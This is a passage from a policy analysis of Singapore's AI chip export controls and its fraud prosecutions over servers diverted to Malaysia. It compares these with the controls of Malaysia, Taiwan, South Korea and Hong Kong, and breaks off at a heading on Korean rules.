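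Enforcing American rules would also make it harder for Singapore to treat China and the United States alike. China has its own export controls that apply abroad, and Singapore could hardly enforce American rules against Chinese companies while refusing to enforce Chinese rules against American ones. Helping with inspections is easier to defend, because Singaporean officials can offer similar help to any partner and decide each time what to allow.

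*Out of Control*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law, argues that the American foreign direct product rule has grown beyond what international law permits and is becoming a tool of economic pressure. International law lets a state act against some conduct abroad that threatens its security. That principle seems a reasonable basis for stopping advanced processors from reaching a military laboratory, but a weaker one for requiring a license for every sale between two Singaporean companies. The argument is little help to a company that needs chips from Nvidia, because Nvidia will obey American law even if the rule violates international law.

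Critics of Singapore's policy can point out that a trader who makes no false statements escapes punishment, even if the goods reach the same buyer. Wong's promise of "clear and firm" action against companies that circumvent foreign controls therefore covers more conduct than prosecutors can charge.

The policy now also carries more risk for Singapore. Before November 2026, Singaporean companies could buy advanced chips without a licence even though their government did not enforce American rules. BIS now considers a country's export controls and cooperation when deciding on each licence application, so Singtel may wait longer for its processors if American officials think Singapore does too little. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that, under the rule, the United States could also respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations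 when countries tolerate evasion.

In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, Kevin Chen, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, sees the rule as a sign that Washington will act alone on chips even at the expense of its partners. He expects Congress to pass stricter laws, including one requiring exporters to verify a chip's destination before getting approval. If so, offers of cooperation may not be enough to win an exemption. Full enforcement might not be enough either, because the rule gives no standard that a country can meet to come off the list, and the UAE got better terms partly because of its military ties and its investments.

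Singapore's refusal to enforce American law is reasonable, but its own law gives it few ways to stop a harmful sale that the exporter declares honestly. If Singapore adopted the EU's control-list entries for AI chips, a customs officer could stop an undeclared B300 server under Singaporean law, and the government could show BIS a stronger control system. The entries would still not cover a sale to another company in Singapore or the rental of a server that stays there, both of which the American rule covers.

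## Investigating diversion: the Singapore server cases

Singapore has charged five people and six companies over the purchase and resale of servers that went to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. The main charges are for lying to the servers' suppliers and for handling the proceeds of those lies. None is for exporting without a permit. Police have also investigated Megaspeed, a cloud computing company, but have not brought charges. The United States put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026. As of 5 December 2026, no court had decided whether any of the allegations were true.

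### The Aperia case

The investigation began with an anonymous tip. K Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, said on 3 March 2025 that the tip had not come from a foreign government and that the United States had made no request in the matter (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). On 26 February, police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records (Singapore Police Force, *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation*, 2025). Prosecutors charged three men on 27 February.

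Two of the men, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, were the chief executive and head of sales of the Aperia Group, a set of Singaporean companies. The third, Li Ming, controlled a separate company called Luxuriate Your Life. According to Malay Mail's *Nvidia chips for DeepSeek?* (2025), the first charges alleged that Wei and Woon conspired in 2024 to assure a supplier that only the authorised end user would receive certain servers. Li allegedly named his company as the end user of other servers in 2023.

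On 6 March 2025 prosecutors identified Dell as the supplier in the first case and added a second charge against Wei and Woon over Super Micro Computer, another American server manufacturer, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore adds charges for duo held in server fraud case* (2025). They also added a charge against Li for unauthorised use of a bank account. Bangkok Post's *Singapore case raises questions about US chip export curbs* reports that the court refused all three men bail that day.

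The arrests came a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that rivalled leading American ones. American officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through Singapore, and local media linked the arrests to DeepSeek, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore charges 3 with fraud linked to movement of Nvidia chips* (2025). Shanmugam said the Singaporean case was unrelated. He said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, that the servers had then gone to Malaysia, and that investigators believed they might contain Nvidia chips, but he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Singapore has published no evidence that any of the servers reached DeepSeek.

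Prosecutors charged the next defendant, Jenny Lim, more than a year later, on 2 April 2026. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) identifies her as chief financial officer of Aperia International. The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that she was accused of conspiring with Wei and Woon to convince Dell that Aperia International would be the end user of servers it bought in 2024.

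Prosecutors brought many more charges in July 2026. The Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) lists eight fraud charges each against Wei, Lim and Woon. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus that one of the Aperia companies would be the end user. Three Aperia companies face eight fraud charges in total, because the executives allegedly made the statements on the companies' behalf. The Independent Singapore (2026) reports that these were the first charges against companies in the investigation.

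According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, in two communications with Super Micro in November 2023, Li allegedly claimed to be an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and said that the company would keep the servers and lease them to others. The company itself faces two fraud charges. Prosecutors have also charged Li with helping to run a business for a fraudulent purpose and with helping a director of another company neglect their duties.

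Police have prohibited the sale or transfer of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Prosecutors allege that about S$38 million of the money Wei used to buy the bungalow came from crime. The money laundering charges against Lim and Woon concern about S$1.2 million paid into their personal accounts, of which about S$1 million was allegedly criminal proceeds.

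The fifth defendant, Shi Bingzhe, came to court on 13 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* reports that he faces 41 charges, all for acquiring the benefits of criminal conduct. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, for more than US$100 million in total. These figures come from charge sheets reported by CNA and summarised by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg (2026). Superphi faces six charges and NJ Global Financial 35, one for each transaction.

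If the total was close to US$100 million, the average was roughly US$110,000 per server. That would be cheap for a server with eight H100s, so the batch may have included less powerful machines. The authorities do not claim that every server contained Nvidia chips.

Shi's lawyer objected to electronic monitoring and said his client was cooperating, but the court ordered the monitoring. Prosecutors had asked for bail of S$300,000. The next hearing for Shi and the two companies is on 4 January 2027.

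### Fraud charges instead of export charges

The fraud charges rely on section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, which had been in force for less than four months when Li allegedly wrote to Super Micro. The section took effect on 28 July 2023, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* (2023). Parliament had passed it in 2019 to deal with schemes where a victim is hard to identify. The ministry gives the example of banks that submitted false figures to manipulate Libor, a benchmark interest rate. Section 424B covers fraud connected with a contract for goods or services, while a companion offence, section 424A, covers fraud unconnected with one, as the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia (2023) explains.

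Under section 424B, a person commits an offence by making a false representation "fraudulently or dishonestly". Unlike the older offence of cheating, this does not require a deceived victim. The representation need not be material either, according to the text of the section in LawPlayer's *Fraud by false representation, non-disclosure or abuse of position*. So the charge would not fail merely because Super Micro's sales staff never believed Li or would have sold the servers anyway.

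The table compares the main offences charged with the export offence under the SGCA, which prosecutors have not used.

| Offence | Main facts to prove | Maximum for an individual, per charge |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud by false representation | A false statement, made fraudulently or dishonestly | 20 years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Acquiring benefits of crime | The property came from crime, and the buyer at least had reasonable grounds to believe so | 10 years, a fine of S$500,000, or both |
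| Fraudulent trading | Knowingly helping to run a business for a fraudulent purpose | 7 years, a fine of S$15,000, or both |
| Export without a permit (SGCA, first conviction) | The goods needed a permit and left Singapore without one | 2 years, a fine of S$100,000 or three times the goods' value, or both |

Only the fraud and laundering charges expose the executives to long prison terms. The maximum term for fraud is ten times as long as for a first unlicensed export. Fines could be very large for either export or laundering offences. The maximum fine under the SGCA rises with the value of the goods, and for servers worth US$100 million (about S$129 million) it could reach S$387 million. A company that acquires criminal benefits faces a fine of up to S$1 million or twice their value, whichever is higher, which would be about S$258 million for the same servers.

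Singapore has not publicly explained why it did not bring charges under the SGCA. It has not said which server models were involved, whether any of them needed an export permit, or whether the exporters had one. The closest it has come to an official reason is Shanmugam's statement that making false representations in Singapore about the servers' final destination breaks Singaporean law. Asked whether the government would tighten its rules on moving chips and servers, he said the existing laws were adequate and the issue was enforcement, but he did not rule out later changes.

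Shanmugam's account also differs from the charges on who may have been deceived. He told reporters that declarations to Singaporean agencies, including customs documents, might have been inaccurate, in which case the agencies would have been defrauded. But the published fraud charges concern statements to private suppliers. He had warned that the information was preliminary and that the final charges might differ. Prosecutors may have stopped pursuing the customs documents as the evidence developed, or they may still be investigating them.

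Export and fraud charges require different evidence. For an export offence, prosecutors would normally have to show that each server was on the control list when it was exported. That depends on the processors inside and how they were connected. For example, a server with eight H100s is listed, but one with eight of the newer B300s is not. A fraud charge doesn't require this evidence, because lying about a server's end user is an offence whether or not the server is listed.

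The Aperia charges may not depend on finding the servers either. If an executive told Dell that an Aperia company would be the end user while Aperia International was arranging to sell the servers to Superphi, the statement was false wherever the servers ended up. Investigators can look for proof in the emails to Dell and the sales records in Singapore. They would need foreign evidence to show that the servers reached China, but the published charges do not allege this.

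Prosecutors still have to prove dishonesty. The Ministry of Home Affairs says section 424B does not criminalise genuine business mistakes or ordinary contractual disputes. A company that planned to run the servers itself, lost its main customer and then sold them has not necessarily committed fraud. The new offence does not require an identified victim, so arguing that suppliers who were paid in full suffered no harm looks like a weak defence. Full payment could still bear on whether a defendant intended any wrongful gain or loss. An unexpected change of plan would be hard to believe after 41 resales over nine months, unless the sales to Aperia had an innocent explanation that has not yet emerged.

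The charges against Shi and the two buyers depend on the fraud charges. Police treat the 917 servers as the benefit of a crime because Aperia International allegedly obtained them by lying. According to Head Topics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*, police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe this. If the court finds that Aperia did not defraud its suppliers, the servers are not the benefit of a crime. But if prosecutors succeed, the same reasoning could apply to a trader further down the chain who never spoke to Dell or Super Micro but ignored obvious signs that a seller had misled those companies.

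Fraud law can serve as export enforcement only if the seller asks who will use the servers. Dell and Super Micro had reason to ask because American rules restricted where the servers could go. If a smaller distributor sells without asking, the buyer has no need to lie. Singapore's use of fraud law therefore depends partly on foreign export controls, even though its government does not enforce them.

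### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese video game company. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, put Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia hardware at about US$2 billion. Bloomberg later estimated that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*.

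Some of this hardware is suspected of having gone on to China. Renting computing power to Chinese customers from a data centre in Malaysia was generally legal at the time, but sending them the servers without an American licence was not. The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *The Alice Huang associate accused of funneling Nvidia chips to China*, reports that Megaspeed did both and that Li Ming, the defendant in the fraud case, took part in major decisions there. Each report relies at least partly on unnamed sources. Li's lawyers declined to comment, and the Singaporean charges do not name Megaspeed.

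American and Singaporean officials investigated Megaspeed separately at first. The US Department of Commerce began its investigation in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list. Singapore's police and customs service had meanwhile included Megaspeed in an investigation they opened in February 2025.

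On 24 June 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspected Megaspeed in Singapore. This was a post-shipment verification, in which officials check that goods have arrived and that the buyer is using them as declared. Alice Huang, a senior Megaspeed executive, was present. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Singapore first learned of American interest in the company through this visit, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). Singapore's own investigation had by then been running for about four months. Singaporean police interviewed Huang the same day and impounded her passport because she lived abroad.

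Singapore's investigation concerned what the companies had declared. The ministry said that Megaspeed and others had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and that police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to those declarations. Police could not determine this from declarations made in Singapore, so they needed records from the countries the servers came from and went to.

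In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They did find that Huang had given them inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed. They issued a stern warning, returned the passport on 26 February and barred her from coming back to Singapore. Huang left the same day. The ministry said it had dealt with other cases in a similar way.

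Even after the warning, police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people in the wider case. None of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began, which makes interviews difficult and could delay any trial, even if the missing records arrive.

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed International and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. It will review licence applications to supply them with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diverting advanced computing products, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. BIS did not specify the products or their alleged recipients in the notice.

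The listing is consistent with the Singaporean police decision because the two governments applied different standards. BIS can list a company because of a future risk, without a trial, whereas a Singaporean prosecutor has to prove a specific offence in court. The published notice therefore shows that American officials distrust Megaspeed, but it contains little that outsiders could use to test the smuggling allegation.

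Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" and complies with American export controls, and that Huang left the company in August 2025. Alibaba also objects to the listing of Apex Enterprise Solutions, its Singapore subsidiary, which it says has never diverted restricted chips. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* reports, citing an unnamed source, that Apex had paid about US$4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing capacity in South-east Asia. The source called such prepayments common in the industry, so a large payment from a Chinese customer does not by itself show that chips were diverted.

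American politicians have criticised the listing mainly for being late. It came 17 months after the inspection, and Senator Pete Ricketts said that the Department of Commerce still owed Congress an explanation. Ten days before the listing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the company was not yet on the list. The delay probably mattered more for other suppliers, who had no public warning, than for Nvidia's direct sales, which Nvidia says it had stopped in June 2025.

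The reach of the listing is also in dispute. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, noticed that the listing lacks the usual footnote extending such a ban to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. A BIS spokesperson disputed that the omission narrows the ban, saying that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. Another official said that existing rules already cover AI chips shipped abroad. If so, the missing footnote matters mainly for other foreign-made goods, such as less advanced chips.

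### Singapore's complaint about American help

Singapore's investigators say they asked for American evidence and got little. Shanmugam announced in March 2025 that Singapore had requested information from the United States and Malaysia, and offered to support any American investigation in return. On 12 November 2026 the Ministry of Home Affairs complained publicly about the response.

The complaint centres on Super Micro, which the ministry said had given Singaporean investigators only "limited cooperation". At a meeting on 7 July 2025, Singaporean police and prosecutors asked American authorities to help persuade the company to cooperate. From September 2025 police repeated the request several times to the US Department of Justice and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The ministry said it had still received only limited information or assistance about Super Micro.

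Super Micro disputes this. It says it has voluntarily provided information and engaged with every request from the Singaporean authorities, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*. It also says Megaspeed was never its customer. If that is right, its records would help more with the Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life charges than with Megaspeed. But a company can also buy a manufacturer's servers through a reseller, so Super Micro's records might still have been useful in the Megaspeed case.

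By 5 December, no American reply to the specific complaint had been reported. The US Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement about Megaspeed on 16 November, four days after Singapore's, and emphasised cooperation. They said that American agents had worked with Singaporean officers on the June 2025 inspection, and that the Justice Department had since taken the lead in a criminal investigation of the company. That investigation might be a reason to withhold evidence, but neither department has said so.

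In a separate case, American prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two other men in March 2026 with conspiring to divert about US$2.5 billion of AI technology to China. Super Micro itself is not a defendant. The men allegedly used a company in South-east Asia as a go-between and set up fake equipment to pass inspections.

Singapore has kept the dispute from spreading. It said on 16 November that it had agreed to continue discussing Megaspeed with Washington. When asked about the affair the next day, Josephine Teo, the digital minister, urged people to consider the whole relationship (*S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, The Straits Times).

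The complaint nevertheless has some merit. The US now considers how much a country helps with enforcement when deciding on its chip licences, and Singapore can reply that its police spent more than a year asking for evidence about an American company. Singapore's record is not perfect, since Huang was free to leave nine months before the American listing. But under Singaporean law, police could hardly keep the passport of someone they did not have enough evidence to charge.

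### What Nvidia's billing figures measure

American suspicion of Singapore stems largely from its share of Nvidia's reported revenue. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent in the third quarter of Nvidia's 2025 financial year and 18 per cent over the full year, second only to the United States. A city-state of about six million people has no obvious use for that many processors, and after DeepSeek's success some American lawmakers took these figures as a sign of smuggling.

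The number shows where Nvidia sent its bills. The company said its filings gave "'bill to' not 'ship to' locations", according to Malay Mail's *Singapore reaffirms compliance with US export laws amid DeepSeek-Nvidia chip diversion concerns* (2025). Many of its customers buy through a Singaporean subsidiary and have the goods delivered to the United States or other Western countries. An American cloud company might order processors through its Singapore office for a data centre in Texas, and the sale would count as Singaporean revenue even though the processors never entered Singapore.

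Tan See Leng told parliament in February 2025 that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia billed 18 to 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, so deliveries there were at most about 5 or 6 per cent of the Singaporean billings. The Straits Times instead describes the 1 per cent as the share of the chips that are used in the country.

These figures show that the large billings are not evidence that large numbers of chips passed through Singapore's ports, but they are much less useful for judging how much diversion there was. Tan's figure covers products that Nvidia sold. In the Aperia case, the sellers were Dell, Super Micro and Asus, which buy processors from Nvidia and build them into their own servers. Nvidia would normally have recorded its revenue when it sold the processors to those manufacturers, so servers that passed through Singapore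 on the way to Malaysia could be missing from both the 22 per cent and the 1 per cent.

Nvidia has since begun assigning revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters, so an American company's purchases through its Singapore office now count as American. In its accounts for the 2026 financial year, the United States, Taiwan and China together made up 98 per cent of revenue. The change removes a misleading number, but also the best public indication of how much chip trade companies arrange through Singapore.

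That trade is hard for Singapore to police because most of the evidence is elsewhere. When a Singaporean company has servers delivered straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, Singapore's permit rules do not normally apply and its customs officers cannot inspect the goods. Fraud law could still apply if someone in Singapore lied to the supplier, because the offence does not depend on where the goods went. But the police would first need a lead, such as a tip, a suspicious bank payment or a report from the supplier.

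The Aperia and Megaspeed servers did pass through Singapore, so investigators had local declarations to start from. But Shanmugam said the authorities had "no visibility beyond our borders". The records that would show where the servers went next are in Malaysia.

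## How Malaysia, Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong control the same chips

The servers in the Aperia and Megaspeed cases left Singapore for Malaysia, where a different export control law applies. Malaysia announced a permit requirement for AI chips in July 2025, but the legal text seems to cover only chips with a suspected link to weapons of mass destruction. In Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI processors, sending them to China without permission is not yet a crime. Hong Kong's control list has much the same effect as Singapore's. South Korea, the only one of the four in the Wassenaar Arrangement, puts powerful AI processors on its control list regardless of the buyer.

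| Question | Singapore | Malaysia | Taiwan | South Korea | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Wassenaar? | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Where does the list come from? | Wassenaar (military) and the EU (dual-use) | The regimes; American thresholds for AI chips | The regimes, plus some newer controls of other states | The regimes, plus controls that most members backed | The regimes |
| General entry for AI processors? | No | Only in a catch-all directive | Planned | Yes | No |
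| Control on transhipment? | Shorter list; other listed goods after a long stay | Yes | Certain goods bound for restricted areas | Yes | Yes |
| Catch-all for conventional military use? | No | No | Mainly for proliferation; named buyers also need permits | Long item lists for a few countries, not China | No |
| Effect given to US unilateral controls? | Not enforced, but helps with checks | Partly, through permit documents | Growing, under a trade deal | Own rules, close to the American ones | Refused |

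### Malaysia's directive on AI chips

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, said that all exports, transhipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin would need a permit, effective immediately, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations* reports that the ministry meant the requirement to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the Strategic Items List, the country's main control list. Listed chips always need a permit. Meanwhile, the ministry used section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all control for unlisted items.

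The directive is narrower than the announcement. The law firm Rahmat Lim explains in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that exporters must notify the ministry, at least 30 days ahead, only when they know or reasonably suspect that a chip may help with a "restricted activity". The Act defines this as supporting weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or dealing with people who do. An exporter who sells B300 servers to an ordinary Chinese internet company and has no such suspicion would not have to notify anyone. Rahmat Lim leaves open whether the ministry will demand notice anyway. But the directive is broader than the announcement in that it applies to chips from any country.

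Malaysia took its technical definitions from the United States. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* notes that the directive's code for chips, 3U090, mirrors the American entry 3A090. A B300 is therefore an "advanced AI chip" in Malaysia, while Singapore's list has no such category. Both countries nonetheless require a permit for a B300 server only if a link to weapons of mass destruction is suspected or another entry applies. A server with eight H100s probably needs a Malaysian permit even if no such link is suspected, provided Malaysia's entry 4A003 has the same speed threshold as the EU's.

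The bigger difference between Malaysia and Singapore is in the documents Malaysia requires. According to Baker McKenzie, an applicant must attach a re-export licence from the originating country and the manufacturer's export classification. A Malaysian official can therefore reject an application because the American licence is missing, without deciding whether the sale breaks American law, but this check works only for traders who apply.

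Malaysia's prison terms are also much longer. Someone who deliberately fails to notify the ministry faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to RM10 million, and even an unknowing offender faces up to five years. A company can be fined up to RM20 million, or about S$6 million. Singapore's maximum fine rises with the value of the goods, so it could be far higher for a large shipment of servers.

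### What Malaysia has found so far

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips and has not required data centres to identify their customers. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* cites industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked the United States for a list of the importers, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Without records of which servers enter the country, customs officers will have trouble detecting re-exports.

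The government has been inconsistent about Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. On 10 November Johari said it was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no foreign request. Three days later his ministry denied having cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips. On 18 November Johari had still seen no documents showing that data centre tenants had re-exported chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. His deputy promised an independent review under Malaysian law. By early December, ministers had announced no charges under the directive.

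Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said that the country had not approved the shipments. They may still have been legal, because an exporter who suspected no weapons link might not have needed approval, and the directive did not exist before July 2025.

Malaysia has accepted the American rule of November 2026 more readily than Singapore has. "We will comply," Amir said in an interview reported by The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The government has pledged to tell data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve the companies that Washington added to the Entity List that month. Johari plans to tell all 117 approved data centre projects about the American requirements once Washington officially explains them.

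Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their processors, but only the processors subject to US export controls, as Johari explains in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. If the law keeps that definition, a change to the American rules will change what Malaysian companies have to report. The digital ministry expects to present a data centre bill to parliament in 2027, so the disclosures may come too late for operators who need an American licence by February.

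This approach has critics in Malaysia. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* reports a parliamentary debate on Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States, which includes an article on aligning with American export controls. One member asked whether Malaysia would have to follow American sanctions on China, its largest trading partner, with 17.7 per cent of its trade in 2025. The ministry had earlier said that a separate article, on import restrictions, would require Malaysia to act only on shared concerns.

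### Taiwan's lists and the missing chips

Taiwan takes no part in the regimes' meetings, but its economic affairs ministry uses their control lists to revise its own every year. *Taiwan to add 18 items to tech export control list* (Kao, 2025) describes one such revision, which added quantum computers, advanced 3D printers and some semiconductor equipment. The revision became final in February 2026. Russia had blocked agreement on these subjects in Wassenaar, so Taiwan must have looked beyond the regimes' published lists. Taiwan made the change only three months after the EU did, while Singapore still had not adopted the EU's new entries in December.

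Taiwan left out the AI processors that the EU had listed in the same update. It also lists China as a restricted destination for only 12 types of chipmaking equipment, as 許 (2026) reported for Taiwan's public broadcaster in *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*. The restriction does not cover finished chips or key wafer materials, so a Taiwanese company that sends these to China does not face the criminal penalties that apply to the listed equipment.

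A civilian Chinese buyer could still get a listed item. An official told Kao that the ministry does not intend a blanket ban and issues permits after confirming that the goods will not contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

Taiwan has gone further by restricting sales to named buyers. In June 2025 it added 601 entities, including Huawei and SMIC, to its list of restricted customers (WorldECR, *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list*, 2025). Taiwanese companies must now get a permit before exporting to any of them. Min-yen Chiang, a Taiwanese researcher quoted in Liu's *Taiwan puts companies behind China’s AI ambitions on export control list* (2025), said that only the United States had publicly listed the two companies before. Other experts called the step largely symbolic because American rules already restricted sales to both, but it does give Taiwan its own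 legal basis for acting against a seller. By November 2026 the list had grown to more than 11,660 names.

### Why Taiwan follows Washington

Taiwan has a military reason to control chip exports that the other three lack. China claims the island as its territory, and the sponsors of a bill on chip exports argue that advanced chips smuggled to China could end up in weapons aimed at Taiwan. The United States is also Taiwan's most important partner, although the two have no formal diplomatic relations.

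The commercial risk became clear in late 2024, when chips made by TSMC were reportedly found in a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, and American officials suspected that chips ordered by another Chinese company, Sophgo, had reached Huawei. Reuters, cited by Liu, reported that TSMC could face an American penalty of $1 billion or more. Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, called the discovery a "wake-up call" for the company and the government.

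In February 2026 Taiwan also signed a trade agreement with the United States that includes commitments on export controls, which the Taiwanese news site UDN describes in *出口管制擬升級？*. Taiwan agreed to keep advanced semiconductors and computing items from reaching China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to align its rules with American ones, including the foreign direct product rule. It also agreed to control exports for national security reasons, not only to prevent proliferation. This last change would probably matter most for AI, because the ministry could then refuse a sale unrelated to weapons of mass destruction.

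### Taiwan's server cases and the planned offence

Taiwan has no law that fits these cases, so its prosecutors, like Singapore's, have relied on other offences. In May 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung sought to detain three people over AI servers made by Super Micro. Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026) calls this Taiwan's first crackdown on semiconductor smuggling. In August, the prosecutors indicted nine people, including an employee of Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two people who worked for Super Micro's Taiwan unit. Eight face charges of breach of trust and document forgery, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan indicts nine over alleged illegal export of AI servers to China*.

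The defendants allegedly ordered 130 B300 servers from Super Micro, claiming they would install them at a rented site in Taiwan. Prosecutors say that 74 of the servers reached China. According to Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and 8 went to Japan and then Hong Kong. Customs officers stopped the other 56, which were also bound for Japan. Company staff were supposed to visit any customer buying more than eight such servers. The Nvidia manager allegedly authorised the release of the chips. Prosecutors call him the "key figure" in the case and want the maximum five-year sentence for him and three others.

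The government now plans to make such exports a crime in themselves. On 12 October the economic affairs minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that Taiwan would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its control list, but he gave no date, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. A separate bill from ruling-party legislators would add a ban on unlicensed exports of certain chips to China to the Foreign Trade Act. The maximum sentence would be 10 years, according to UDN's *我擬限制晶片、半導體關鍵材料及零組件出口至中國大陸？*, including for people who send the chips through a third place, the method allegedly used for most of the 74 servers. An economist at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research told UDN that the bill was largely a statement of policy and that enforcement would fall short.

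In response to the American rule of November 2026, the ministry said that Taiwanese manufacturers mostly build to order, so their American customers would apply for the licences (UDN's *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026)). This makes sense for a cloud company that orders directly from a factory, but it helps less when the servers are already with a buyer in Taiwan who secretly plans to export them, as the Keelung defendants allegedly did.

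### How South Korea lists AI processors

South Korea belongs to all four regimes and holds the Wassenaar chair for 2026. On 28 February 2025, without waiting for consensus in the regimes, it added 21 items to its control list, including AI chips, quantum computers and 3D printers. The trade ministry said it had focused on items that most regime members had agreed to control, according to SBS's *양자컴퓨터·3D 프린팅 등 21종 수출 통제 전략물자 추가*. The controls were therefore plurilateral and took effect more than eight months before the EU's.

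South Korea's first entry for AI chips covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 6,000 and could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. A designer could therefore avoid the control by slowing a chip's connections to other chips without slowing its processor. Since 1 September 2026, a TPP of at least 6,000 has been enough by itself, as the law firm Yulchon explains in *Korea’s Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026). The entry now has the same code as the EU's, 3A501.a.16.

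The AI chip entry cannot have come from decisions of the four regimes, although the firm Yulchon attributes the 2026 changes to them. Another firm, BKL, more accurately refers to regimes "and comparable multilateral cooperation" in *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026).

Korea's entry is still narrower than the American one because it has no test for performance density. It therefore leaves out Nvidia's A100, which the American and EU lists cover. The B300 is far above the limit in all three lists.

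This control has little effect on South Korea. The ministry said in 2025 that few Korean companies exported the AI chips it was listing. The country's main contribution to AI hardware is high-bandwidth memory, which Samsung and SK hynix supply for Nvidia and AMD processors, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sees limited impact from new US tariff on advanced chips*. TPP measures processing performance, so a threshold based on it doesn't suit memory, and BKL mentions no new memory entry among the main changes. American law already covers some of this memory, so South Korea seems to leave much of the control of its most valuable AI product to Washington. Jo (2026) reports in *Nvidia scandal raises export risks for Korean chipmakers* that Samsung and SK hynix could face stricter compliance demands if American officials examine Nvidia's sales more closely.

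Controls on chipmaking equipment have caused more difficulty. Some permits that used to take a few days now take more than two months, according to *Çip ihracatında izin krizi* (Oral, 2026), and costs have risen by up to 20 per cent for companies that redesign their products to avoid the restrictions.

### Korean rules on resale and military use

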